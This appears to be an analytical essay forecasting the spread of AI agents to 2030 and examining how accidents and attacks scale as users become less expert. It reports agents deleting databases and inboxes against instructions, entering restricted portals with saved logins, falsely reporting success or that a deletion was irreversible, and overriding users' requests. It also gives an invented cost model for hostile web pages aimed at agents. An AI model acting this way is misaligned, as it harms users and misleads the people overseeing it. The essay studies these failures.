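More than a quarter of Muse users shop with it, and the average purchase is over $200. Yet half of American adults told pollsters that they were uncomfortable with an agent using their card. Early Muse users are more trusting than most people, but their behaviour suggests that some people who say they are uncomfortable will still let an agent buy things for them when it's convenient.

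Meta also expects a network effect. An agent can do more to reschedule a dinner or sell a bicycle if the other person has an agent too, so each new user would make Muse slightly more useful to the rest. This would increase q, the imitation parameter in the Bass model, by giving people a reason they largely lack now to get an agent when others do.

The 25% is less impressive than it sounds because some of these people, like some in The Information's weekly count, may only have read a message from Muse, and most accounts were only a few weeks old. Epoch AI raised a similar doubt about the claim that Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, had 1 billion monthly users, since some may have triggered it once by accident inside another app.

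Cost is the more serious problem in the short run. Zuckerberg called Muse "very compute-intensive" and expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Until then, Meta can cover the cost with its advertising profits. OpenAI has less money to spare, since it expects to burn $45 billion this year and is struggling to raise $20 billion, according to reports cited by Forlini. If efficiency gains stall, companies may have to ration agents even among people who want them.

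### The case for slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue instead that AI's impacts would arrive gradually even if its capabilities kept improving quickly. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took time to transform society. In their newsletter of the same name, they say they don't expect AI's capabilities to stall.

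The essay *AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from laboratory to society into four stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers develop a capability, a company turns it into a product, individuals learn to use the product, and organisations, laws and habits adapt to it. Narayanan's slides on the essay illustrate the stages with, in order, language models, AI code editors, individuals making simple apps, and extreme personalisation. A better model speeds up the early stages but does little to change a bank's rules about who may sign in to an account.

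An agent may be able to handle a florist's wedding orders today, but the florist still has to connect it to the order book, decide which refunds it may give and find out what the insurer thinks of it. These steps don't get ten times faster when the model does. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious cost of keeping it.

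Their best evidence about consumers comes from ChatGPT. OpenAI had offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, for nearly a year. Hardly anyone was using them, even though users already had the app, were in the habit of using it, and could get a better answer by choosing a different model from a menu.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 with a switch that chose the model automatically, people no longer had to learn which model to use, and use of thinking models rose sharply. If ChatGPT started an agent whenever a request called for one, occasional use of agents could rise just as quickly, and many of the new users might not know that they had used one.

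The slow view still has supporters despite the rapid progress of 2026. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI may transform society but still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, makes an exception for a future discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) argues that people are adopting generative AI in an entirely ordinary way.

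In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) describes returning from several weeks away when it would have been easy not to think about AI at all, and suggests that the whole change could take a century. The article appeared the day after Meta launched Muse, so it isn't evidence against any change since then, but it illustrates how little most people's days had changed by that point.

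The two sides disagree less about agents than their slogans suggest, because Meta counts accounts and daily users, while Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with changes in how people and institutions work. Half of all adults could occasionally ask an agent to book a table without much else changing. The main disagreement is over whether people will give agents continuing responsibilities, and whether better models can remove the obstacles to that.

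Better models can probably remove some of these obstacles. An agent can explain its own settings, connect to the order book and suggest sensible refund limits, which would shorten the learning stage for a florist with no technical staff. It can't give itself legal authority over a bank account or compensate a customer for a ruined wedding. The optimists therefore have the better case on occasional use, and Narayanan and Kapoor on standing delegation, at least for the next year or two.

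### Which published forecasts have come due?

Several companies and researchers have published expectations specific enough to check. The research firm Forrester included two in *The State Of GenAI And Consumers For 2026*, which it wrote around the end of 2025. OpenAI's hopes for ChatGPT agent are another.

| Expectation | Made | Result by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users will use ChatGPT agent (OpenAI's internal hope) | 2025 | Missed, with a peak of 0.6% |
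| ChatGPT will probably pass 1 billion weekly users in the "coming months" (Forrester) | About the end of 2025 | Correct, though it took until about July |
| 10% of consumers will try AI glasses in 2026 (Forrester) | About the end of 2025 | Due at the end of the month |
| Efficiency gains will allow OpenAI to offer dots more widely (Adam Fry of OpenAI) | November 2026 | Correct within a month |
| 2027 will look "pretty much like the world in 2025" (AI as Normal Technology) | September 2025 | Not due |
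| Muse will become over ten times as cost-efficient (Meta) | October 2026 | Due in October 2027 |

The correct forecasts were about the audience for a chatbot and the cost of running models. The forecast of how many people would use an agent was wrong by a wide margin. Even in September 2026, after another year of progress and a new product, the share was only about 3%. Three results are too few to prove a pattern, and an internal hope isn't quite a forecast, but the results are a reason to discount predictions of use based mainly on what the technology can do.

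Forrester also predicted that moving from instructing AI to delegating to it "takes time" and depends on trust and control. That is probably right, but it can't be tested without a number or a date. The expectation about 2027 is nearly as hard to test. OpenAI's agents had far more users in late 2026 than ChatGPT agent had a year earlier, but most people still didn't use one. Narayanan and Kapoor also say their view is as much a prescription as a prediction.

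### A forecast for 2027 and 2030

The ranges below are the author's forecast, dated 5 December 2026. The author gives each range about an 80% chance of containing the true figure.

Occasional use means that, at least once in December of that year, a person used a self-running agent or someone at a firm used one for its business. Standing delegation means that an agent handled an ongoing task throughout the month, such as watching bills or answering customers, and could act on at least one account without a new request each time. It counts even if the agent asks for approval before some actions. Everyone with a standing delegation also counts as an occasional user.

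| Population and kind of use | Late 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, occasional use | 2–10% | 12–40%, most likely about 22% | 30–75%, most likely about 55% |
| US adults, standing delegation | 0.5–2% | 3–15%, most likely about 7% | 12–50%, most likely about 28% |
| Small firms in rich countries, occasional use | 3–15% | 12–45%, most likely about 25% | 35–80%, most likely about 60% |
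| Small firms in rich countries, standing delegation | 0.5–4% | 3–18%, most likely about 8% | 15–60%, most likely about 35% |

The consumer range for 2027 is based on chatbot use. If 60% of American adults use a chatbot by then, up from about half, and a fifth of those people also use an agent in a given month, 12% of adults will be using agents monthly. If two-thirds do, the share will be 40%. A fifth is plausible even if people still have to choose to use an agent. Two-thirds would probably require the most popular chatbots to start agents automatically.

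Standing delegation should grow more slowly, because it requires continuing access to someone's accounts. In the SEON poll, only 34% of American adults would let an agent see their calendar. To reach the top of the 2027 range, almost half of those adults would have to have handed over a continuing task. Reaching 50%, the top of the 2030 range, would require a large change in attitudes. Such changes do happen when a product works well for several years.

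The ranges for small firms are a little higher than those for consumers because a firm counts as a user if even one employee uses an agent, and because firms have more repetitive paperwork than households. The ranges are also less certain, because the starting figures are less reliable and many owners may get an agent as part of their booking or accounting software, where surveys could easily miss it.

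By 2030, the differences between the curves matter less than two other uncertainties. One is whether most people will want standing delegation, as they do washing machines, or only a large minority will, as with browser extensions. The other is how fast AI progresses. If AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly, that would be the discontinuity Narayanan sets aside, and the high ends of the 2030 ranges could prove too low.

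| Forecast | What would move the 2027 range | What would move the 2030 range |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, occasional use | Up if ChatGPT or Google starts agents automatically for ordinary requests. Down if a survey that defines "agent" finds under 8% monthly use in mid-2027. | Up if people over 65 use agents at half the rate of younger adults by 2028. Down if the share using any chatbot stays near half. |
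| US adults, standing delegation | Up if a quarter of the people who set up Muse in 2026 still use it daily a year later. Down if providers ration always-on agents because of cost. | Up if banks routinely refund agents' mistakes. Down if most users still switch agents on for one task at a time in 2028. |
| Small firms, occasional use | Up if common accounting and booking programs include an agent at no extra charge. Down if most firms use only bots that answer questions. | Up if official surveys find more than a third of small firms using agents in 2028. Down if firms with under ten employees lag far behind the rest. |
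| Small firms, standing delegation | Up if owners stop checking routine replies and keep the agent. Down if many firms disconnect agents after a costly error. | Up if insurers cover agents' mistakes at an ordinary price. Down if owners remain liable for errors they can't realistically catch. |

An observation in the table should usually move the most likely figure in a range by about a quarter. For example, if a survey found only 6% monthly use in mid-2027, the figure for the end of that year would fall from 22% to about 16%. If ChatGPT started using agents automatically, the change should be larger, to perhaps 30%, because this would remove the step at which most people now stop.

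OpenAI's next count may be an earlier check. The author expects the company's agents to have between 100 and 600 million weekly users at the end of 2027, if it still counts them separately. Adding 25 million users every 70 days, as it did last summer, would bring the total to about 200 million by then. A count near 90 million at the end of March 2027 would suggest that the summer's jump came mostly from a launch, and would make the low half of the consumer range more likely. A count near 250 million would be good evidence that people are copying one another, though it wouldn't show where adoption will level off.

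## Which failures grow as the users become less expert?

As agents spread, accidents will become more common because more people will be using them. Whether the number of accidents per user also rises depends on who the new users are and what their agents can do without asking. Accidents, rather than attacks, account for most of the harm on record. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected 253 reports of agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026. Of the incidents it analysed, 72 had caused harm outside a test or demonstration, and 62 of those involved no attacker. In those 62 cases, the agent carried out its task but missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one. The most common harm was lost data.

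### How ten times the users could mean 21 times the accidents

The rates in this example are invented. Suppose an agent has 10 million users, of whom 80% are experts. In a month, 1 in every 1,000 experts and 4 in every 1,000 non-experts have an accident that loses them money, data or a day's work. That makes 8,000 accidents in each group and 16,000 in total.

Later the agent has 100 million users, 80% of them non-experts. At the same two rates, they have 340,000 accidents a month, which is 21 times as many as before with 10 times the users. The average monthly rate has more than doubled, from 1.6 to 3.4 accidents per 1,000 users, although no individual user's risk has changed.

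Suppose instead that non-experts mostly use hosted agents that can't permanently delete files or spend more than a few dollars without asking, and that these limits lower the non-expert rate to 0.5.

| Non-expert rate (invented) | Users | Accidents among experts | Accidents among non-experts | Total a month | Per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 per 1,000 | 10 million, 80% expert | 8,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 1.6 |
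| 4 per 1,000 | 100 million, 20% expert | 20,000 | 320,000 | 340,000 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 per 1,000 | 10 million, 80% expert | 8,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 per 1,000 | 100 million, 20% expert | 20,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 0.6 |

With the lower rate, the average falls from 0.9 to 0.6 as non-experts join, but the total grows nearly sevenfold. A provider could truthfully announce that accidents per user had fallen by a third while receiving a record number of complaints. If the limits arrive while the agent is spreading, the total rises from 16,000 to 60,000, a little under four times. To keep it at 16,000, the average would have to fall to 0.16 per 1,000, a tenth of the original rate.

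Failure rates per user also depend on how much each person uses an agent. Judging by their shares of users and requests, people who got Comet at its general release each made about a quarter as many agent requests as earlier users, partly because they had had it for less time. If non-experts use agents similarly little, they could have four times as many accidents per task as experts without having more per month. That would no longer hold once they gave agents standing tasks.

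### Which case is closer to the truth?

A provider could settle this by comparing accidents per 1,000 delegated tasks between experts and non-experts who use the same agent on the same settings. It would need a short test of what users know, because job titles are a poor measure of expertise. It would also have to check a random sample of finished tasks to find accidents that nobody reports. It could then give a random half of new users stricter settings to measure how much restrictions lower the accident rate. No provider seems to have published figures like these.

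Some indirect evidence comes from chatbots. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used language models to label about 27,000 ChatGPT conversations for the user's skill with AI and for signs of failure. With two unusual groups of conversations excluded, 64% of conversations with the most skilled users contained a failure, compared with 24% for the least skilled. The skilled users attempted harder tasks and objected when something went wrong. Only 22% of their failures left no visible sign, compared with 86% for the least skilled.

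Multiplying these figures gives hidden failures in about 14% of the skilled users' conversations and 21% of the least skilled users', even though the least skilled users asked for easier things. A provider that counted only complaints would therefore conclude that experts have far more trouble. The skill and failure labels aren't fully independent, though, since a user who corrects a mistake looks skilled partly because there was a mistake to correct.

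Practice with agents may not turn a non-expert into an expert. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. Those who rated their programming skills higher oversaw it more effectively. Experience with agent tools made no detectable difference to whether people fixed defects, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

The case for a lower failure rate among non-experts rests on protections that work regardless of what the user knows. Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt 96 incidents offline and ran agents based on five current models through them. In the rebuilds without an attacker, the agents repeated the harm in 20% to 31% of runs, depending on the model, and in at most 1% once the researchers had removed the hazard. When the researchers added a confirmation step instead, the agents caused no harm. A warning that named the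 hazard after each tool output cut harm to 2% with one model, but somebody has to know the hazard to name it. The confirmation result is also optimistic, because the simulated user approved only actions the task called for, and a real user may approve actions without checking them.

### What spreadsheet errors suggest about expertise

Spreadsheets are the best-measured precedent for people automating their own work. Raymond Panko's research review, *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors*, found that 88% of the 113 working spreadsheets audited since 1995 contained errors. Even careful people can produce faulty spreadsheets, because small error rates add up over many formulas. If a person gets 2% of formulas wrong, a sheet with 50 independent formulas has a 64% chance of containing at least one mistake. By the same arithmetic, an agent with a 1% chance of error at each step would make at least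 one mistake in 39% of 50-step tasks.

Even experienced spreadsheet users made many errors. In a 1987 experiment, Polly Brown and John Gould asked nine experienced users to build three spreadsheets each. They were quite confident in their work, but 44% of the spreadsheets had errors. In 1998, Panko and Ralph Sprague gave students a simple problem about the cost of building a wall. About a third of the less experienced students got it wrong, as did about a quarter of those with at least 250 hours of practice.

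A third against a quarter is a ratio of about 1.4, well below the 4 in the invented example. The most experienced group had only 17 people, so the true ratio could be higher. Still, the low ratio is a reason to doubt that experts avoid most accidents.

Experts and non-experts may not suffer equally from their mistakes. A wrong spreadsheet formula does no damage until someone relies on the result, so a colleague has time to spot it. An agent may act on a mistake before anyone can check it, for example by emailing a customer, so its user's knowledge of backups and permissions matters more.

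### Vague requests and access that is too broad

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, to clean up their desktop and lost a folder holding about 15 years of family photographs. The user couldn't see which files the agent was removing. The request would be clear enough between two people who share a house, because both would know to keep the family photographs. The task wasn't technical, and anyone with a messy computer might have asked for the same thing.

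Someone who knew how agents fail might have asked for a list first, or let the agent work on a copy. Non-experts are less likely to take such precautions, so these accidents should grow with their share of users unless the models get better at guessing what people would mind losing. There is some sign that the models are improving. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused no harm in five of the rebuilt incidents that at least four of the earlier models had repeated. One was another Cowork accident, in which the agent had deleted placeholders for files stored in iCloud.

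Overly broad access has caused problems for experts too. PocketOS, a software company, managed its web domains with an access token (a password for programs) that could also delete live data, though this was not obvious. During a routine job, a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor used the token and took about nine seconds to delete the company's production database and all the backups stored with it.

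The household equivalent of that token is a saved login. Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt an incident in which an OpenAI agent had entered Australian government health portals. When the browser held a saved login, agents used it to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 runs. They entered the area in none of the 30 runs without one. People create the same risk when they connect an entire email account because the narrower option takes longer to find. This kind of accident probably becomes more common as users become less expert, although a provider can prevent much of it by making narrow access the default.

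### Deletions and messages that nobody can take back

The two best-known deletions happened to people who knew a good deal about software. In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a service that builds programs from plain-language requests, reportedly deleted a live company database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). The database belonged to SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. Its founder, Jason Lemkin, had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

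The agent then said that it couldn't undo the deletion. The Stack noted that Lemkin seemed to believe this, although Replit's introductory documentation described a way to restore an earlier version. The rollback eventually worked, according to the summary in Slashdot's *Replit Wiped Production Database, Faked Data to Cover Bugs, SaaStr Founder Says*. Lemkin was an expert in the software business but, on this evidence, close to a non-expert in securing and inspecting the agent. A specialist would have denied the agent access to the live database and tried the rollback before believing its claim.

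Summer Yue's job is to keep AI systems under control, as director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. In February 2026 she asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to wait for her approval. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation to make room, and "it lost my original instruction", Yue wrote in a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

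Yue sent four increasingly urgent messages between 6:00 and 6:03 in the evening, but the agent carried on. She then ran to the agent's computer and stopped the program there. Fortune (2026) reports that she lost her entire inbox, while Wang, Xiao and colleagues put the loss at more than 200 emails. She called it a "rookie mistake".

Her expertise didn't prevent the accident, but it probably limited the damage. She was watching, recognised within about a minute that something was wrong, and knew how to kill the process. A retired teacher whose agent tidies the inbox overnight would find out the next morning. With a hosted agent, the teacher would at least have the provider's stop button, and perhaps a recycle bin that the agent can't empty.

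Sent messages are harder to undo than deletions, because restoring a backup doesn't recall them. Amazon's Alexa once recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees, according to Wang, Xiao and colleagues. The couple found out only when the employee told them.

The same deletion may do more harm to less expert users. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, mostly from programmers. Among the cases with a known outcome, 40% were at least partly unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to fix and 31% were easy to fix. Some of the easy recoveries used git, a program that keeps old versions of code and that most developers use routinely. Few people keep personal files such as photos in git, so permanent losses could grow faster than deletions as the share of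 non-expert users rises.

### Spending, silent errors and tasks that outlive their purpose

A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby. It bought a dozen through the delivery service Instacart for about $31, "all on its own", in his words. He was testing the agent and noticed the charge. Someone who isn't checking might miss a charge that small for weeks, particularly if it recurs.

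Even so, spending may be the easiest accident to contain, because payments pass through a few systems where a provider can set a limit or require approval, as OpenAI now does in its Wallet. Better models help too. In one of the most expensive accidents on record, an agent mistakenly transferred $441,000 from its cryptocurrency wallet. When researchers reconstructed the incident, none of the five current models made the same mistake in the main version, so the researchers had to use an older, weaker model to reproduce it.

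Unnoticed errors are a bigger worry. In one case Lovable, an agent that builds apps from users' descriptions, wrote a login check backwards, so it let strangers in and kept legitimate users out. More than 170 apps went online with the flaw, according to Wang, Xiao and colleagues, and one exposed 18,697 user records. A programmer reading the code might have caught it, but many of Lovable's customers presumably can't read code, since much of the product's appeal is that they don't have to.

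The agent often doesn't help users notice such errors. In 68% of the file accidents where Zhong and colleagues knew how the agent had reacted, it continued as if nothing were wrong. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users to rate different kinds of failure, and the ones users considered most serious were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. If people who regularly use agents find the most serious failures hardest to notice, silent errors are the type most likely to grow as users become less expert, and will be the slowest to show up in any count.

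It is hard to find clear public cases of a consumer's standing task continuing after it has served its purpose, probably because such tasks are new. The nearest documented failure is an agent that keeps running without making progress. Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts about agents and found 6,623 failures, of which this kind was the most common, at 15.4%. One user described an agent that had apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times.

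Permissions can also outlast the reason for granting them. Microsoft's Copilot kept returning stored content from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had deleted them or made them private. A florist who switched accounting programs could have a similar problem if the old agent kept chasing customers for payments that were recorded only in the new program. Users can prevent this by occasionally reviewing what is still connected, but few of the voice-assistant owners in Ammari's survey had ever checked their device's history. An expiry date on every standing task would remove much of the need for these reviews.

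### What goes wrong only when millions use agents

Some failures depend mainly on how many people use agents and hardly at all on their expertise. An accountant's faulty macro affects one office, but a faulty update to a hosted agent reaches all its users because they share the same model and settings. Suppose an update ruins one task in 10,000. A test of 1,000 tasks would miss the fault about nine times in ten. If 35 million people each gave the agent one task that week, the update would ruin 3,500 of them. Once someone notices the fault, the provider can quickly withdraw the update for everyone.

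A service that agents use may also change. In *Experience Rot* (2026), researchers changed a service after agents had learned from earlier tasks how it worked. When the documentation was incomplete, agents with up-to-date experience completed every task and agents without experience completed 63%. Agents with outdated experience completed only 23%, yet they told the user that they had succeeded.

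In one run, the agent said it had scheduled a meeting with two attendees, but the calendar had stored the event with none. If a change to a popular calendar caused the same error, many people's agents could start failing at once while telling users the task had succeeded.

Agents that work for different people can also interfere with one another. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built 77 scenarios in which several users shared something scarce, and tested up to five models in each of four settings. In one arrangement, a single agent, the coordinator, served every user. In another, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another. They usually ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings.

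| What the users shared | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that can talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for software changes before a deadline | Value of changes made in time, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A fully booked clinic's calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

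The fourth setting is the closest to ordinary life. Between 4 and 16 people shared a food order, a restaurant reservation or a trip, and one of them had a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did. In nearly every run someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent placed the order before reading the message. Agents also overrode the request at least once in 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model.

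Larger groups could leave most agents inactive. When the number of Claude Sonnet 5 agents sharing the computing budget rose from 4 to 16, the share that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

These results come from simulations designed to contain a shortage, so they don't show how often agents collide in real life. The comparison also favours the coordinator because it has access to everyone's requests. In practice, a group of friends would all have to share their budgets and medication details with one company's agent. Some of the gap is easy to close. After Paliskara and colleagues gave the clinic's agents firmer instructions about same-day bookings, the separate Opus 5 agents succeeded 95% of the time and beat the coordinator. But a clinic can only instruct agents that accept its instructions, and patients can't change how other people's agents behave.

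Encounters between agents will grow faster than the number of users. If 5% of people have an agent and people meet at random, both sides will have one in 0.25% of dealings between two people. At 25% adoption, the share rises to 6.25%, which is 25 times as many encounters from five times as many users. In practice, people don't meet at random, and friends and colleagues tend to adopt the same tools, so collisions between agents may appear earlier in some groups.

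### Why incident databases can't settle the question

Incident databases record only accidents that become public, which is more likely when the victim is well known or technically minded. On Replit's support forum, *Lost of database records* describes a user who lost every record in a project's only database, could not restore it and waited days for help. *LOL, "I have some concerning news about your existing data"... Database gone* describes a similar loss. Lemkin's loss became international news, but these two stayed on the forum. Of the 290 reports of damaged or leaked files, 205 came from GitHub, a website for programmers, so such records will mostly show experts' accidents.

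Incidents that reach the news may still be recorded late or inaccurately. The AI Incident Database created its entry on Yue's deleted emails, *Incident 1542* (2026), almost four months after the event and from a single news report. Wang, Alam and colleagues had to correct 76 of their 253 records and found two that contradicted their sources. In one of those, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, according to a headline, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed the deletion to human error.

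The databases also miss many public cases. When Wang, Xiao and colleagues compared two of them, one had 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the other had 16, but only six appeared in both. If the databases had found incidents independently, that overlap would imply about 53 such incidents in total, and together they recorded 30. Because both rely on press reports, they overlap more than they would by chance, so the true total is probably higher. The estimate also excludes losses that people kept to themselves.

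Asking users directly about failures isn't a simple remedy. Only 36 of the 73 experienced users whom Mittal and colleagues surveyed could describe a specific failure from memory, though the users recognised many more when shown written scenarios. The failures they recalled unaided were unrelated to the ones they turned out to have experienced most.

Even a complete list of accidents wouldn't show how many users and tasks there were in total. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, list 487 events, 92 of them failures without an attacker, and warn that such a catalogue can't provide failure rates. Of those 92, 87 did real harm. Near misses must be far more common than that suggests, but people rarely post about them, for example when an agent almost deletes a folder.

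In the records that Wang, Alam and colleagues analysed, incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. A larger number of users could explain the whole increase, and so could less expert users, bigger tasks or journalists who had learned to look for such stories.

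## How does the spread change the threats?

Attackers caused only 10 of the 72 harmful incidents that Wang, Alam and colleagues analysed. Their share may grow, because an attack that loses money against a few thousand enthusiasts can become profitable against millions of ordinary users. This happened with macros and browser extensions, and it has already partly happened with OpenClaw.

### When does it pay to attack agents?

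A simple version of the attacker's calculation is:

expected gain = N × p × V − C

N is the number of agents the attacker can reach, and p is the chance that the attack works on any one of them. V is the average value of what the attacker can take when it works, and C is the cost of the whole attack.

Suppose a hostile web page costs $2,000 to prepare and takes an average of $50 through each agent it fools. These figures are invented.

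| Agents that read the page | Chance of success | Takings | Gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | $500 | −$1,500 |
| 1 million | 0.1% | $50,000 | $48,000 |
| 1 million | 0.01% | $5,000 | $3,000 |
| 1 million | 0.001% | $500 | −$1,500 |

The attack breaks even when its success rate, p, equals C / (N × V), which is 0.4% with 10,000 agents and 0.004% with a million. If the number of users grew a hundredfold, a provider would have to make its agent a hundred times harder to fool to offset the growth.

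Spread clearly raises N, although a hostile page reaches only the agents that visit it. The effect of spread on p is less certain. Non-experts may grant broader permissions, but they more often use hosted agents with protective settings. Hosted agents are very similar, so a trick that fools one will probably fool many others until the provider fixes the problem.

The average value of an agent to an attacker may fall as agents spread, because early users were more likely to have cryptocurrency or access to a company's servers. In the example, if V dropped from $50 to $10, the attacker would need 200,000 agents instead of 40,000 to break even at a 0.1% success rate. But an ordinary inbox is still valuable, since it can receive password resets for a person's other accounts.

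Turning stolen logins into money takes effort for each victim. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley argued in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) that many technically easy attacks never happen because the average victim isn't worth the effort. If AI can sort through stolen data cheaply, more victims will be worth attacking.

### Twenty-seven years of Word macros

Word macros suited attackers well in the mid-1990s because most offices had Word, people exchanged documents constantly, and a document could run a macro as soon as someone opened it. The Concept virus of 1995 did little except copy itself into other documents. In March 1999, the Melissa virus also spread by email. When someone opened an infected document, it was sent to the first 50 entries in their Outlook address book, so the next people received it from someone they knew. The FBI estimated that Melissa disrupted about a million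 email accounts and cost $80 million in clean-up and repairs.

Microsoft added warnings about macros but let users decide whether to run them, and attackers put instructions in their documents to click "Enable Content". The company began blocking macros in files from the internet by default only in 2022, 27 years after the Concept macro virus. It paused the change that July after complaints, then resumed it. Microsoft took this long partly because many businesses relied on macros for ordinary work.

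The security company Proofpoint found that attackers' use of attachments with macros fell by about two-thirds between October 2021 and June 2022, as Microsoft announced and introduced restrictions on macros. Changing the default apparently reduced these attacks, which years of warnings hadn't done, but some attackers switched to other file types, whose use rose sharply.

### Extensions that changed hands

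Attackers could reach people who already trusted a browser extension by buying the extension or stealing access to it. The developer of The Great Suspender, which put unused browser tabs to sleep, sold it to an unknown buyer about eight months before Google removed it from Chrome's store in February 2021. It had more than two million users when it was removed. In December 2024, attackers tricked an employee of Cyberhaven, a data security company, into giving them access to the company's extension. They published a malicious version that could reach about 400,000 users, and Cyberhaven had it taken down about a day later.

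Removing a malicious extension within a day is unusually fast. Sheryl Hsu, Manda Tran and Aurore Fass, in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (2024), found that extensions containing malware stayed in the store for an average of 380 days. They counted 280 million installs of such extensions over about three years, though fewer people were affected because one person can account for several installs.

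Expertise offered users little protection when the browser extension The Great Suspender changed owners. Someone who had read every line of its code in May 2020 would still have received the buyer's version as an automatic update. The same could happen with an agent's skills.

### How OpenClaw ended up on the open internet

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger wrote OpenClaw as a weekend project. He first called it Clawdbot and then, for a few days in January 2026, Moltbot. The project drew two million visitors in one week. According to Cruz's analysis for the security company Bitsight, *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, Steinberger warned that "Most non-techies should not install this" and that it wasn't finished. The installation screen also carried warnings.

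Many people still created exposed instances, which are self-hosted agents whose control interface anyone on the internet can reach. Cruz traces this to the appeal of an assistant that works from anywhere. Online influencers recommended renting a cloud server, which can cost as little as $5. OpenClaw blocked the user's first attempt to connect from outside and suggested a private network, but most people don't know how to set one up, and some users searched for a way around the block instead. OpenClaw still required a password, but the password could be a single letter.

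An error message from a safeguard looks much like any other error to a non-expert. Each of these steps made the agent work better, and none had a visible drawback.

Security companies disagree about how much users were responsible for this exposure. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* describes the software as accepting only local connections by default, while SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype* describes it as open to the whole internet on installation. Cruz found that the installer asked the user to choose. The initial setting may have depended on the version or the installation method.

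### Were there 21,000 exposed instances or 500,000?

Censys, which scans the internet, saw the number of exposed OpenClaw agents rise from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) found over 17,500 three days later. In mid-February, Constantinescu (2026) relayed a SecurityScorecard figure of more than 135,000 in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*. Claw Times, reposting a VentureBeat interview, gave almost 500,000 in late March, but CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) found 63,070 on March 31.

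| Date in 2026 | Count | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Page titles with either of the project's two older names (Censys) |
| 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 | Distinct instances added up over daily scans of the usual port (Cruz) |
| February | 40,214 | Matches for the project's icon (SecurityScorecard) |
| 12 February | Over 135,000 | SecurityScorecard's continuing scans (Constantinescu) |
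| Late March | Almost 500,000 | A live search of Censys data during an interview (Claw Times) |
| 31 March | 63,070 | A search of Censys data for confirmed, recently scanned instances (CyberDesserts) |

The 30,000 includes instances that their owners had already switched off. SecurityScorecard first searched for page titles and found 24,034, then searched for icons and found 40,214. The difference is partly due to this change of method, though the company describes it as growth within 24 hours. Another circulated figure, 42,665, is close to the 42,900 internet addresses that SecurityScorecard reported, so it plausibly describes the same period.

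An instance isn't necessarily a separate person or machine. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, the 40,214 instances initially shared only 28,663 addresses. The count of 135,000 was much higher than others reported the same day. A wider search probably explains the difference better than a rush of new users.

We can't tell from the later figures whether exposure was rising or falling. CyberDesserts compares its count of 63,070 with the February peak and concludes that exposure had fallen by about 53%. But the interview figure was eight times as large, even though it came from the same company's data at about the same time, so the two searches must have counted different things. The early growth is much better established, because Censys and Cruz each used one method throughout and both found a steep rise.

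### Exposed, vulnerable and attacked

Most of the exposed instances that Censys found still asked for an access token, so a stranger could find them but not necessarily get into them. SecurityScorecard flagged 15,200 instances, or 35.4%, as vulnerable to a complete takeover of the machine. Infosecurity Magazine had earlier reported 63% as vulnerable. These figures are based on signs such as old software versions, and SecurityScorecard didn't break into the machines to check.

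Its count of instances linked to earlier breaches is even less stable. It rose from 549 to 53,300, more than the number of addresses the company had found. An instance could qualify because the organisation hosting it appeared in old breach records, which is weak evidence that anyone had attacked the agent.

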